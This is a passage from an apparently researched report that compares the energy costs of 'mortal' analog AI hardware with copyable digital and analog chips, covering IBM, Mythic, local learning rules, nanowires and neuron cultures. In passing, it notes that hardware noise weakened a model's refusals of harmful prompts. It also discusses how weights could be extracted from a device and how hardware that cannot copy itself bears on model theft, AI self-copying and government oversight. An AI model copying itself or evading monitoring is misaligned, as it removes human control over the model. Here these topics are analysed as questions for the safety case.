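As an illustration, suppose that training takes 5 × 10^26 operations and that the hardware performs 5 × 10^11 operations per joule. T is then 10^15 joules, or about 280 GWh. Let 100,000 copies share the training, each on a machine that draws 10 kilowatts (kW). The digital fleet's training then adds only as much energy to each copy as the copy uses in 12 days of running. The mortal device takes much longer to repay its learning:

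| Energy advantage (k) | Device learns everything for itself | Distillation cuts learning to 1% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 350 years | about 3.5 years |
| 100 | about 32 years | about 4 months |
| 1,000 | about 3 years | about 12 days |

The last column divides the energy used to train one digital teacher among an assumed 100,000 students, but it leaves out the energy the teacher uses to produce its answers. The 1% is also an assumption. If it is right, distillation shortens the repayment time as much as a hundredfold improvement in the hardware would.

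Without distillation, a device that lasts five years would need an energy advantage of about 630 to break even. The earlier example needed only 51 because its assumed training energy was much smaller relative to its running energy. With the advantage of about 33,000 implied by Hinton's rough figures, the device would make up the energy used for learning in a little over three weeks.

### How realistic the inputs are

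This report assumes that training takes 5 × 10^26 operations, a figure nobody outside the leading companies can check. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the developers of several recent frontier models have not disclosed their full training computation or energy use. The assumed figure is about 74 times what *Apertus* reports for its 70-billion-weight model.

The assumed efficiency is close to what that model's developers achieved. Their estimate of 5 GWh for the whole run implies about 3.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. The figure rises to about 5.6 × 10^11 if we count only the main run's 6 million GPU-hours and assume the same power per chip. Real training runs fall well short of their chips' theoretical peak speed. Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% of it, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

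These efficiency figures leave out cooling and some of the other equipment in a data centre, which could roughly double T. Failed runs and experiments would raise it further. The *Apertus 1.5* project received about 9 million GPU-hours in total, while the logged training runs used about 2 million. The repayment time is proportional to T, so doubling the training energy doubles every figure in the middle column. (A mortal developer would need experiments too, but not separate ones for every device.)

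The estimate of running power, r, is well supported for one server. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports 1.12 million GPU-hours for its 32-billion-weight base model, which works out at about 10.8 kW for a server with eight GPUs, including cooling and other overheads. But each copy of a frontier model may need several servers. If each copy runs on 32 GPUs, in line with the "few dozen" that Epoch AI mentions, r is about four times as large and the repayment times are about a quarter as long, which would partly or wholly cancel the effect of a higher T.

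The number of copies hardly affects the results as long as it is much larger than k. With a million copies instead of 100,000, a mortal device with k = 1,000 would still take about three years to offset its learning. Demand for running models seems to be growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity.

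These comparisons cover only energy, and electricity is just part of the cost of AI. A fair estimate of k would also require comparing mortal hardware with copyable analog chips, not just with today's digital ones.

### The time a single device needs to learn

Low energy use doesn't make a device learn faster. A machine that draws 10 kW would take about 3,200 years to use 10^15 joules. A mortal device that is 1,000 times as energy-efficient would need a thousandth of that energy to learn the same things, but it would also draw a thousandth of the power, so it would take just as long. (The 95 years in the earlier example assumed a speed that suits a much smaller model.) If distillation cut the work to 1%, learning would still take about 32 years at the device's normal power. Even with that saving, to finish in a year the device would have to run 32 times as fast during learning as in use,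 or learn from far less material.

So no company would train 100,000 separate mortal devices the way developers now train frontier models, even if the energy figures were favourable. Mortal hardware would need a learning method that gets much more from each example, as the brain seems to do. Digital developers might be able to adopt that method too, which would reduce T for both kinds of hardware.

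Mortal hardware looks much better on small tasks, where learning can take little energy compared with running. Suppose a digital device could learn to recognise faults in one particular motor using as much energy as it needs for a day of normal operation. Within three hours of running, a mortal device with k = 10 would save more energy than it used to learn. Copying is also less useful here, because another motor might sound different and each device would have to adjust to its own machine. Mortal hardware also looks better when only a few copies are needed. With ten copies or fewer, devices with k = 10 use less energy from the beginning.

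For general-purpose AI, distillation from a digital teacher is the most plausible way to shorten a mortal machine's learning, but it weakens the safety case. Someone has to train the teacher and keep it running, and the teacher can be copied. A company that sold only mortal machines could still depend on a frontier model that someone might steal or release, and that model would already be able to do most of what the mortal machines could.

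## IBM's analog chips: real savings, but weights that can still be copied

Mortal hardware has to compete with digital chips and with analog chips whose weights can be copied. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of these analog chips, built by IBM, works and gives detailed measurements, including its energy use.

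### How the chip multiplies

Like the memristor grids described earlier, a basic analog memory grid stores weights as conductances, takes inputs as voltages and adds up the currents on each wire. Suppose two cells on the same wire have conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens, and their inputs are 0.3 and 0.1 volts. The cells pass 0.6 and 0.5 microamps, so the wire carries 1.1 microamps. That total is the sum of each input times its weight, the calculation neural networks perform most often.

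IBM's chip uses phase-change memory, a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and poorly when they are disordered. Electrical pulses set how much of each cell is crystalline. A conductance can't be negative, so the chip represents a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. It keeps the input voltage fixed and represents larger inputs with longer pulses. The charge that builds up at the end of each column is the result. A circuit converts that charge back into a pulse, which can sometimes go straight to another grid without becoming a digital number.

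The chip has 34 grids, with about 35 million memory cells in total. At two cells per weight, it can hold at most 17.8 million weights.

### What IBM measured and what it projected

The first test was small. A network that recognises 12 spoken keywords scored 86.14% on the chip and 86.75% in software.

The second used a 45-million-weight speech transcription network from MLPerf, a standard set of industry benchmarks. It needed five chips and more than 140 million cells. The network gets 7.45% of words wrong in software and got 9.48% wrong on the chips. The researchers reduced the chips' error rate to 9.26% by spreading the most sensitive layer over more rows to average out noise. They describe this result as 98.1% of the software's accuracy, which amounts to about 24% more errors.

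The researchers ran the five chips one at a time. They put the whole test set through the first chip, saved the outputs, swapped in the second chip and continued from there. An ordinary computer did the calculations between layers. The researchers measured each chip's power, but they simulated the timing of the full system and estimated the energy of the digital circuits it would need.

Chip designers usually give efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt, which is the same as trillions of operations per joule:

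| What the figure covers | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analog grid alone | 20.0 | Measured |
| Most efficient of the five chips | 12.4 | Measured |
| All five chips on the speech task | 7.09 | Measured power, simulated timing |
| Five chips plus digital circuits | 6.94 | Projected |
| The same, with the noise-averaging method | 6.70 | Projected |

At the last of these efficiencies, the system would process 547 recordings per second per watt. The best digital entry in the benchmark processed 39, which gives the 14-fold improvement that IBM projects. The estimate leaves out some parts of a real machine, such as voltage regulators. But the comparison is fair to digital hardware in that it assumes the digital systems save energy by processing recordings in large batches, while the analog system handles one at a time.

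An earlier simulation of a more integrated design predicted 40 to 140 times the efficiency of leading graphics processors. The two results use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but the lower one is based on much more measurement.

Model size is another obstacle. Rewriting the cells is slow and takes a lot of power, so every weight needs a permanent place on a chip. At the density of IBM's chip, a model with a trillion weights would need about 56,000 chips.

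### Language models on analog hardware

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models in simulation, using noise measurements from IBM's other 2023 analog chip. IBM Research had reported that this 64-core chip was as good as digital hardware at computer vision.

The simulated noise lowered the average score of Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with more than 3 billion weights, from 70.0% to 62.0% on nine tests, and its score on school maths problems from 79.9% to 58.5%. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its original outputs while random noise disturbed its weights. They also clipped the largest weights, which let the smaller ones use more of each cell's range. After this training, the average score under noise was 66.2%, a loss of 3.8 points instead of 8.0. Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, lost 4.6 points instead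 of 9.8.

The extra training used 20 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as the original training. For the larger model, it took about 230 hours on 96 older graphics processors. A developer would need to do this only once and could then use the result on any number of chips.

Noise also made the original Phi-3-mini less likely to refuse harmful prompts. It refused 82% in software but only 73% with noise. The retrained version refused about 81% under the same noise. Developers who test a model's safety on digital hardware should therefore test it again on the analog chip.

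The same training also helped digital hardware. When Büchel and colleagues rounded the retrained model's weights to 4 bits, as developers do to run models more efficiently on digital chips, it scored 66.6%, slightly better than its 66.2% under analog noise. An analog chip with this accuracy should therefore be compared with an efficient 4-bit digital system, against which its energy advantage would be smaller than against 16-bit arithmetic.

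Most of these studies involve small models. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), earlier work on large language models covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Li, Wu and Chen used models with up to 8 billion in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026). They left the original weights fixed on the analog grids and trained a much smaller set of new weights to adapt the model to its task and to the hardware's errors.

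Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Autoregression* that diffusion language models tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as models that write one token at a time. Most language models work this way and can't revise a token once it's written, so an error caused by noise affects everything that follows. Diffusion models start with a masked passage and refine it over several rounds. The team took some of its measurements on a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory. If the result holds for larger models, changing the type of model could make analog hardware more useful without any improvement in the chips.

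### Why the gain shrinks in a full system

An analog chip saves energy only on the work it does. Suppose that work originally took a share f of a system's energy, and the chip does it with 1/k of the energy. The remaining share, 1 − f, stays the same. The whole system then becomes more efficient by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If f = 0.9 and k = 1,000, the improvement is only about 10. Making the analog part even better would hardly help, because the other tenth of the energy would remain. A hundredfold improvement requires f to be at least 0.99, however efficient the analog part is. (Here k describes one part of the machine. The result of the formula is the energy advantage of the whole machine, which is what matters for repaying the cost of learning.)

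The limit is stricter for a whole data centre. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that graphics processors use about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If their energy use fell a thousandfold and nothing else changed, the data centre would become only 1.7 times as efficient. In practice, some of the other 60% would be saved too, because chips that use less energy need less cooling.

Much of the remaining energy goes into converting digital inputs into voltages or pulses and, usually, converting the results back into digital numbers. Mythic, an American analog chip company, put nearly 20,000 analog-to-digital converters on each of its first-generation chips, according to *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI’s power wall*, a page from its investor DCVC. IBM's chip avoids some conversions by sending pulses directly between grids. Even so, moving and converting data was the main reason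 its efficiency fell from 20 trillion operations per joule for the grid to 12.4 trillion for the best chip. The fifth chip was the least efficient. It held only about 1.8 million weights but still had to run much of the communication network.

Analog circuits also need exponentially more power and area as their precision increases, according to Büchel and colleagues. Averaging repeated measurements illustrates the problem. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the error, which takes four times as many measurements if the errors are independent. IBM's speech system had an effective precision of about 4 bits. Raising it to 8 bits by averaging alone would take 4^4, or 256, times as many measurements. Designers have better methods than averaging, but these still require extra power and area, so designers train networks to tolerate noise instead.

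Some work has to stay digital. In IBM's speech system, analog grids did about 325 operations for every digital one, yet the digital operations accounted for an estimated 2.5% of the energy. Language models need more digital work. A step called attention compares each token with earlier ones, using numbers that change with every prompt, so the chip can't store them in advance. Büchel and colleagues assumed that digital circuits would do this step at 16-bit precision. Attention's share of the work grows as the text gets longer.

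Engineers are also trying to run attention on analog hardware, but attention is sensitive to noise. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that errors affecting the first and most recent tokens of a text do the most damage. Protecting these tokens reduced average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, from 33.91 to 11.95.

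### Digital chips keep improving

IBM researchers say in *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* that analog chips are getting faster and more efficient, but so are digital ones, so "we're competing with a moving needle". Epoch AI estimates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by roughly 40% a year, doubling every two years.

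At that rate, digital hardware improves by a factor of g in ln(g)/ln(1.4) years. It would match a 14-fold advantage in about 8 years and a thousandfold advantage in about 21. If the trend has held since IBM published its results in August 2023, digital chips have become about three times as efficient, and the same analog system would now lead by a factor of about five.

A design that takes a long time to develop therefore has to aim well beyond the efficiency of today's chips. If engineers needed ten years to build a device a thousand times as efficient as current digital hardware, it would be only about 35 times as efficient as the digital hardware available at its release. In the earlier example, a device that learned everything for itself had to be 630 times as efficient to break even within five years.

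Software could shorten these times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, quotes several estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Analog chips can use many of these improvements too, because a model that needs fewer operations uses less energy on both kinds of hardware. Other improvements come from adapting software to digital chips. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) examines a year of such changes, which reduced energy use for the same model on the same hardware. If digital-only gains added 20% a year to the hardware trend, digital chips would match a 14-fold analog advantage in about 5 years and a thousandfold one in about 13.

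Analog hardware is also improving. Halving the time IBM's best chip spent collecting charge raised its efficiency by about 25%, though it raised the error rate by a percentage point. But the industry improving digital chips already sells enormous numbers of them, while analog developers still have to show that theirs work at the scale of large language models.

### Why the saving does not require mortality

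For the transcription test, IBM's researchers programmed the standard MLPerf weights into the cells without retraining. The projected 14-fold saving therefore doesn't require giving up the digital copy.

The language-model results support Wu and colleagues' view that training with imperfections makes weights easier to transfer. Büchel and colleagues tested each model with ten random patterns of noise, which is roughly like loading the same file onto ten different chips. On school maths problems, the original Phi-3-mini's score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points across these patterns, compared with about 1 point after training with imperfections. A company that wants an accurate analog product therefore has a strong reason to make its weights less dependent on any one chip.

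IBM's chips also need the digital copy for maintenance, because the conductance of phase-change memory drifts over time. After more than a week without reprogramming, the transcription error rate had risen by 0.4 points. Ambrogio and colleagues expect a chip to work for days or weeks before its weights have to be rewritten. Without a master copy, the chip would gradually lose what it had learned unless it could keep relearning it.

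IBM's researchers also tuned each chip by correcting the scale and offset of every column, but there are far fewer corrections than weights, and the owner of a new chip can repeat the tuning.

A more extreme proposal, in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), is to build analog machines that each run one model with unchangeable weights. These machines would give up programmability for the greatest possible efficiency. The owner of such a machine couldn't load its model onto an ordinary analog chip, which could make theft or self-copying harder. But the manufacturer would still have the design and could build the same model many times, so the developer would keep the main commercial benefit of training once.

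The case for mortal hardware therefore depends on what it saves beyond a copyable analog chip. If a mortal device were 1,000 times as efficient as digital hardware and a copyable analog chip were 14 times as efficient, the mortal device would be only about 71 times as efficient as the analog chip. That smaller advantage would have to make up for training each mortal device separately, while the analog chip's owner could train one model and load it onto every chip.

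### Would engineers restore copying anyway?

The strongest argument that mortal designs could still save more comes from Jacob Cannell, who has written about the physical limits of brains and computers. In an online exchange with the essayist Gwern, he argued that the densest, fastest and most energy-efficient circuits need analog synapses, which make it hard to extract what the circuit has learned.

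Gwern accepted that copying such a device would be much harder than copying a file, but thought that engineers would solve the problem almost as soon as it mattered. He compared the effort to a few hundred graduate students and engineers working for a few years, which is small next to the effort of creating human-level AI. He suggested three methods:

- Engineers could add connections that read the signals between some of the layers. A second device could then learn to reproduce these signals as well as the final answers, which would make distillation easier.
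- The owner could distil the device into an ordinary digital model once. After that, the owner could load the digital version onto any number of analog devices.
- Engineers could feed artificial inputs to both the original and a blank device, changing one bit at a time. By comparing the outputs, they could work out equivalent weights for one group of layers after another.

The third method could be quick on a chip like IBM's. To find every weight in a grid with 512 inputs, an engineer could measure the output with all inputs off and then with each input on in turn, which takes 513 measurements. IBM's chip needs 2.1 microseconds for a full pass, so this would take about a thousandth of a second. A trillion weights would fill about 3.8 million such grids, and measuring them one after another would take a little over an hour. If noise meant repeating every measurement 100 times, the job would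 take about five days.

That calculation assumes access to the inputs and outputs of every grid. Without that access, an engineer would have to infer the weights of many layers from the final output, which is much harder. Even accurately read weights might work poorly in a second device, as copied weights did in Jin and Chaffey's mismatched circuits.

Cannell largely agreed with Gwern, saying that he had deliberately called such systems only "more" mortal and that copying was mostly a question of speed and expense. But he maintained that extracting the knowledge becomes more expensive as designs become more advanced. They therefore disagreed about how much efficiency a designer would lose by keeping a way to read the device. Gwern expected a few extra connections to preserve most of the energy savings. This seems plausible, since a circuit used only for copying would draw little power the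 rest of the time, but the connections would still take up space.

Whether a company would choose extraction depends on how many copies it wants. Gwern's second method has a one-time cost, which a company with 100,000 devices could spread across all of them. Even an expensive extraction would be worthwhile if the alternative were to train every device separately. A mortal design would probably stay mortal only where copies had little value or the owner had some other reason to prevent copying.

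### Mythic's near-failure and return

Mythic has tried to sell copyable analog hardware. Its chips store weights in flash memory, the kind used in memory cards. The company ran out of money in November 2022, after raising $165.2 million but before earning any revenue (Manners, *Mythic strapped for cash*, 2022). Investors rescued it the following March with another $13 million (EIS, *Mythic revived*, 2023).

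In December 2025, Mythic announced a $125 million funding round and claimed that its chips were 100 times as energy-efficient as standard graphics processors (Mythic, 2025). However, Microchip's *Mythic® Selects memBrain™ Technology from Silicon Storage Technology®* (2026), a press release from the supplier of the memory cells, says that Mythic's next generation of processors is only "targeted" to be up to 100 times as efficient. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists the next processor for 2027.

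Mythic also needs digital hardware. Mythic (2026) announced that it had bought Videantis, a German company that designs digital processors. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026) in *Mythic and Videantis* that analog chips can only multiply matrices, which he called "95% of the problem". He didn't say whether he meant 95% of the operations or of the energy. If he meant energy, improving only the analog part could make the system at most 20 times as efficient. For the whole system to become 100 times as efficient, the digital part would have to become about 5.5 times as efficient, even if the analog part improved a thousandfold.

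The memory cells in Mythic's next chips suit a product that receives regular updates. Microchip rates them for 100,000 write cycles and ten years of data retention. An owner could load a new model every day for the whole ten years and use less than 4% of the cycles. Learning in place could wear the cells out much sooner. The long training run in the earlier example had 600,000 steps, so if each step used up a full write cycle, the cells would exceed their rating after a sixth of the run. (Weaker pulses might cause less wear.)

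Honda, Mythic's most prominent partner, also has good reason to want copyable weights. The two companies plan to develop a chip for driver assistance and automated driving, and they expect to test prototypes in vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s. A carmaker that has tested a driving model will want to install the same model in every car and correct faults across the fleet, which it couldn't do with mortal chips.

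Mythic nearly failed in 2022 even though its hardware could load models customers had already trained. Its trouble could have had many causes, including poor timing. But a start-up selling mortal hardware would face the same manufacturing and accuracy problems, and would also have to persuade customers to give up their existing models and train again on every device.

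## Devices that learn in place: physical networks and living neurons

The analog chips from IBM and Mythic run models trained on a digital computer. A few machines instead learn by themselves, and what they learn exists only in the state of the device. They include circuits whose transistors adjust themselves, random tangles of nanowires, and cultures of living neurons.

### Why backpropagation fits them badly

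As Hinton recognised, backpropagation needs an accurate model of every component, and nobody has one for an analog device whose parts all differ. Inaccuracies in the model also multiply from layer to layer. If the model overstates every layer's response by 5%, the error signal is about 2.7 times too large after passing back through twenty layers.

Running the hardware in reverse is difficult too. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) points out that the device also has to store every layer's activity until the error signal arrives.

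Local learning rules avoid these problems. Each element adjusts itself using only what it can measure at its own position, so training doesn't require an accurate model of the whole device.

### Settle, nudge, adjust

Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, built a network that learns in this way. Its adjustable elements are transistors that act as variable resistors. Training repeats three steps:

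1. The researchers apply the input voltages and let the circuit settle. This is the free state.
2. They apply the same inputs but hold the output closer to the right answer. This is the clamped state.
3. Each element compares the voltage across itself in the two states and changes its conductance in proportion to V_F² − V_C², where V_F is the free voltage and V_C the clamped one.

Suppose two equal resistors connect a 0.4-volt input to ground, and the output is the point between them. The output settles at 0.2 volts, but the correct output is 0.3, so the trainer holds it halfway, at 0.25. The voltage across the upper resistor falls from 0.2 to 0.15, so V_F² − V_C² is +0.0175 and its conductance rises. The voltage across the lower resistor rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so the difference is −0.0225 and its conductance falls. Both changes raise the output. Learning stops when the upper resistor conducts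 three times as well as the lower one, because the output then settles at 0.3 volts without the trainer holding it.

The rule works because a network of ordinary resistors settles into the state that uses the least power. Holding the output at the correct value takes extra power unless the network already produces that value, so training reduces this extra power. The total power is the sum of conductance times voltage squared over all the resistors. Once the circuit has settled, a tiny change in one conductance affects the total only through that resistor's own term, because the effects of the resulting voltage shifts cancel out. Each resistor can therefore be adjusted using only its own voltage.

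Dillavou and colleagues built two copies of the network so that both states could exist at once. Each pair of matching transistors shares a capacitor, whose voltage sets the conductance of both.

Equilibrium propagation, a closely related method, pulls the output towards the answer with an adjustable strength, β, instead of fixing it at a chosen value. As β approaches zero, the difference between the states with and without the pull, divided by β, approaches the gradient that backpropagation would calculate. But in a real circuit, a very weak pull produces a signal too small to use. Dillavou and colleagues moved the output halfway to the answer in one task and all the way in others.

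### The largest demonstrations

The network that Dillavou and colleagues built has 32 adjustable elements. It took about five seconds to learn XOR, a function whose output is high only when exactly one of its two inputs is high, and which no purely linear network can compute. The network also learned to fit simple curves. A 2025 paper, *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, still used a network of 32 elements.

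Larger versions exist only in simulation. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of up to 13,664 transistors using a manufacturer's model of a real component.

Memristor experiments have used more physical devices. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, trained arrays to distinguish four species of bear. One of their methods was forward-forward, Hinton's candidate for training mortal hardware. It adjusts each layer's weights so that the layer responds strongly to examples with correct labels and weakly to examples with incorrect ones.

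| Experiment | Adjustable elements | Task | Result | How much was physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dillavou and colleagues | 32 transistor pairs | XOR and simple curves | Learned both | The whole learning network |
| Renaudineau and colleagues, one layer | Memristors in a 32 × 64 array | Four bear species | 69.5% | Multiplication and weight changes |
| Renaudineau and colleagues, two layers | Up to 8,064 memristors | Four bear species | 89.5–89.6% | Weights only; software multiplied |
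| Pandey and colleagues | 147 transistors | Radar signals, two classes | 97.2% | None |
| Pandey and colleagues | 1,247 transistors | Handwritten digits | 98.1% | None |
| Pandey and colleagues | 13,664 transistors | Sentences from a 122-token vocabulary | 94.8% grammatical | None |

The most impressive cases relied partly on digital systems. In the bear experiments, a network already trained on a large image collection reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristors only had to classify those numbers. The simulated language network received its word representations from a digital language model. The simulated network had no hidden layers and processed at most seven tokens at a time. Its sentences came from a small, controlled grammar about quantum mechanics, though most of the sentences it produced were not in its training text.

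A model with a trillion weights, the size in Hinton's example, has about 31 billion times as many adjustable elements as the transistor network that Dillavou and colleagues built, and 73 million times as many as the largest simulated one. They estimate that an established manufacturing process could fit about 10 million elements into 10 square millimetres. At that density, a trillion elements would cover a square metre of silicon, or about fourteen of the 300-millimetre wafers used to make chips. Area is therefore less of an obstacle than making such a network learn.

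The energy results are also mixed. Dillavou and colleagues calculated that their trained network uses 10 to 20 picojoules per element each time it runs, which they describe as a lower bound for the prototype. But the learning circuits draw about 100 milliwatts per element, or 3.2 watts in total. Ten seconds of learning takes about 32 joules, enough to run the trained network 50 to 100 billion times. Even at one run per microsecond, that many runs would take 14 to 28 hours.

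Renaudineau and colleagues project that, with better hardware, learning on their memristors would need only 46% more energy than running the network. They estimate 6 microjoules for changing the weights and 13 for the multiplications. In the laboratory, changing the weights took 251 microjoules, and reading the memristors would have taken about 21,000 at the slow speed of the test equipment.

### Is backpropagation really better?

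One of Hinton's two reasons for preferring digital computing was that backpropagation scales better than any method found for analog hardware. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, has objected that backpropagation's superiority is not settled.

In 2024, the evidence still favoured Hinton. Ororbia and colleagues wrote that the original forms of equilibrium propagation and its relatives generally failed on complex tasks. Huszár's side gained much better support in 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier published *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained a ten-layer network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at full resolution. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Earlier work with equilibrium propagation had reached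 only a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

However, the whole experiment ran on graphics processors. The team chose a type of network that is convenient to simulate, and it isn't clear that physical hardware could run the nudged phase efficiently. Kerjan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of scaling up may come more from the physical systems than from the learning method.

Backpropagation may also owe part of its lead to existing hardware. According to *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025), it won a "hardware lottery", in which the algorithms that best suit existing chips succeed. Local methods might perform much better with comparable investment in hardware designed for them.

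Even so, Huszár's objection answers only half of Hinton's argument, because better local learning wouldn't let mortal devices share weights. The ImageNet experiment also shows that digital developers can use the same method.

### Learned in place, but perhaps still copyable

The learned weights in some of these devices can be copied. Renaudineau and colleagues took the final weights from one of their trained memristor networks, rounded them to six levels and wrote them back into physical memristors. Accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.6% before rounding. The rewritten weights lost nearly three percentage points of accuracy during 25 hours of repeated reading, while the weights learned in place stayed roughly stable, but an owner could refresh a copy or make a new one.

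Pandey and colleagues tested their trained digit network with random differences between transistors, which is like loading the same settings onto different chips. Accuracy hardly fell until the differences were more than ten times the level expected for the simulated component. Jin and Chaffey's flower-sorting circuit was more sensitive, so tolerance to these differences depends on the design.

Where copied settings do lose accuracy, the second device could correct them. In *Lock-in EP* (2026), Tammali and Olin-Ammentorp present a local learning method for networks of oscillators that can train a network from scratch or restore its performance after its trained weights are disturbed. Manufacturers could also use it to tune each device after loading a shared set of weights.

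The transistor networks may need a change that would make them easier to copy. Dillavou and colleagues' networks store what they learn as voltages on capacitors, and these voltages gradually fade. The researchers expect future versions to store each value digitally beside its element. If a manufacturer also added a way to read those values, the machine would be copyable.

### Nanowires: cheap to make, hard to teach

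Nanowire networks are harder to copy because no two have the same structure. Researchers make them by putting a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface, as Rager and Webster explain in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The wires land at random, and electrical signals can change the resistance where the wires cross. Because these networks assemble themselves, they could be much cheaper to manufacture than conventional chips, which need cleanrooms and extremely precise patterning.

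Rager and Webster also expect energy savings, partly because these networks compute and store information in the same place. They cite a potential hundredfold improvement in efficiency and speed for in-memory computing, but copyable analog chips benefit from that too. Their energy figures for nanowires come from single 10-millisecond pulses, which don't show how much energy a working system would use.

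Researchers still lack control of plasticity, meaning they can't change the network's connections so that it learns a chosen task. Rager and Webster knew of no training algorithm that relied only on strengthening, weakening and rewiring the connections. The networks also have mainly short-term memory. Researchers can get around this with reservoir computing, which leaves the network untrained and trains a separate output layer to interpret its signals. The output layer may be an ordinary digital file, but it would be of little use with a different network.

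Rager and Webster expect an external digital computer to train nanowire devices at first. They favour physics-aware training, in which the computer uses backpropagation to find suitable control signals for a physical system. This method requires a good understanding of how the system behaves, which nanowire researchers don't yet have.

Cheap fabrication would also create a safety problem, since a machine's inability to copy itself is less reassuring if almost anyone can build another. Rager and Webster worry that hobbyists could eventually buy kits for making such hardware, which would make AI development harder for governments to monitor and could intensify AI races.

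### Living neurons for sale and rent

Computers made from living neurons are literally mortal because their cells die. The Australian company Cortical Labs announced one, the CL1, in March 2025 at a price of about $35,000. Its human neurons grow on a chip with electrodes that stimulate them and record their activity, while the machine supplies nutrients, controls the temperature and removes waste. The company said the cells could live for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to small clusters of neurons called organoids. It has charged research groups about $500 a month, and its organoids last roughly 100 days.

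The best-known task is the video game Pong. In 2022, researchers from Cortical Labs and several universities reported that a culture of about 800,000 neurons got better at hitting the ball within minutes when electrodes sent it predictable signals after a hit and unpredictable ones after a miss. The culture still played badly compared with even very simple software.

Neurons use little energy, but the equipment that keeps them alive uses more. According to Cortical Labs, a rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. A whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons, uses 20 watts. If each unit held as many neurons as the Pong culture, it would use about 160,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain. Larger cultures could use the same pumps and electronics, so this ratio might fall considerably.

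The short lifespan is a more basic problem. A culture has to be replaced every few months, and nobody can read out all its connections and reproduce them in another, so each replacement has to learn again. These machines make more sense for studying neurons or testing drugs, where a customer wants living tissue and doesn't need to copy what it has learned.

### What more investment could and couldn't fix

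Several weaknesses of these devices look like ordinary engineering problems. Factories could make transistor networks far larger and faster than laboratory prototypes built from separate components, and better memory cells could stop the learned settings from fading. Averaging the changes from many examples before applying them, as digital training does, would also help. Pandey and colleagues call doing this locally in physical hardware an open challenge, but the averaging could happen inside a single device.

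However good the hardware becomes, each device has to repeat at least part of the learning, and so does its replacement. This hardly matters for small tasks. A million devices that each used 32 joules to learn, like the 32-element network, would need about 9 kilowatt-hours altogether. For a general-purpose model, repeated learning is why the repayment times in the earlier examples were so long.

Quality control is harder too. Renaudineau and colleagues trained their single-layer network five times, and its accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.7%. A digital developer could install the best of five models everywhere, but a company selling mortal devices would have to test each one and retrain or discard the poor ones. Better hardware could narrow the range, though the company still couldn't copy one tested model to every device.

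### Uses that need no copies

Mortal hardware has its best chance where each device has something different to learn, as with the earlier example of a sensor that detects faults in one motor by sound. A heart monitor has to learn one patient's normal rhythm, and a small robot might have to adjust to its own worn joints. Much of what these devices learn would be useless elsewhere, and learning locally also keeps confidential data on the device. Pandey and colleagues suggest biosensors, vision sensors and movement control, because the signals are already analog and the device could avoid digitizing them.

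The memristor experiments show how such a product could still benefit from copying. The manufacturer would train a general network once and build it into every device, with a small final section that learns on site. Renaudineau and colleagues retrained the same array several times, switching between bears and birds, although each switch erased what it had learned. Each training run used at most about 1,000 pulses per memristor, and the test devices survived 1.5 million pulses, so a sensor could retrain every day for about four years.

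These products would compete with cheap digital chips that can also adjust a copied model on site. The energy saving would matter most where a battery has to last for years or a sensor runs on power it collects from its surroundings. It would matter less in a factory robot on mains power, whose owner might prefer a backup of several months' learning to a lower electricity bill. Success in sensors would also do little for the safety case, because mortal sensors would replace other sensors rather than frontier models.

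## Startups that promise a thousandfold saving, and the shortage of power

Sensors use little electricity, so making them more efficient would do almost nothing to reduce the power data centres need. Two American startups are targeting data centres directly. Unconventional AI wants to compute with networks of oscillators, and Extropic with circuits that flip at random. Both abandon exact digital arithmetic in the hope of saving energy, as Hinton proposed. Both have attracted large investments, so they offer a test of whether the market would pay for hardware that breaks with digital computing, and whether that hardware would be mortal.

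### Computing with oscillators

An oscillator is a device that repeats a cycle, like a metronome. Its phase is how far through the cycle it is, measured as an angle. Two connected oscillators pull each other's phases together. In the Kuramoto model, which Unconventional AI uses, the phase θ_i of oscillator i changes at the rate

ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i).

Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural speed and K_ij is the strength of its coupling to oscillator j.

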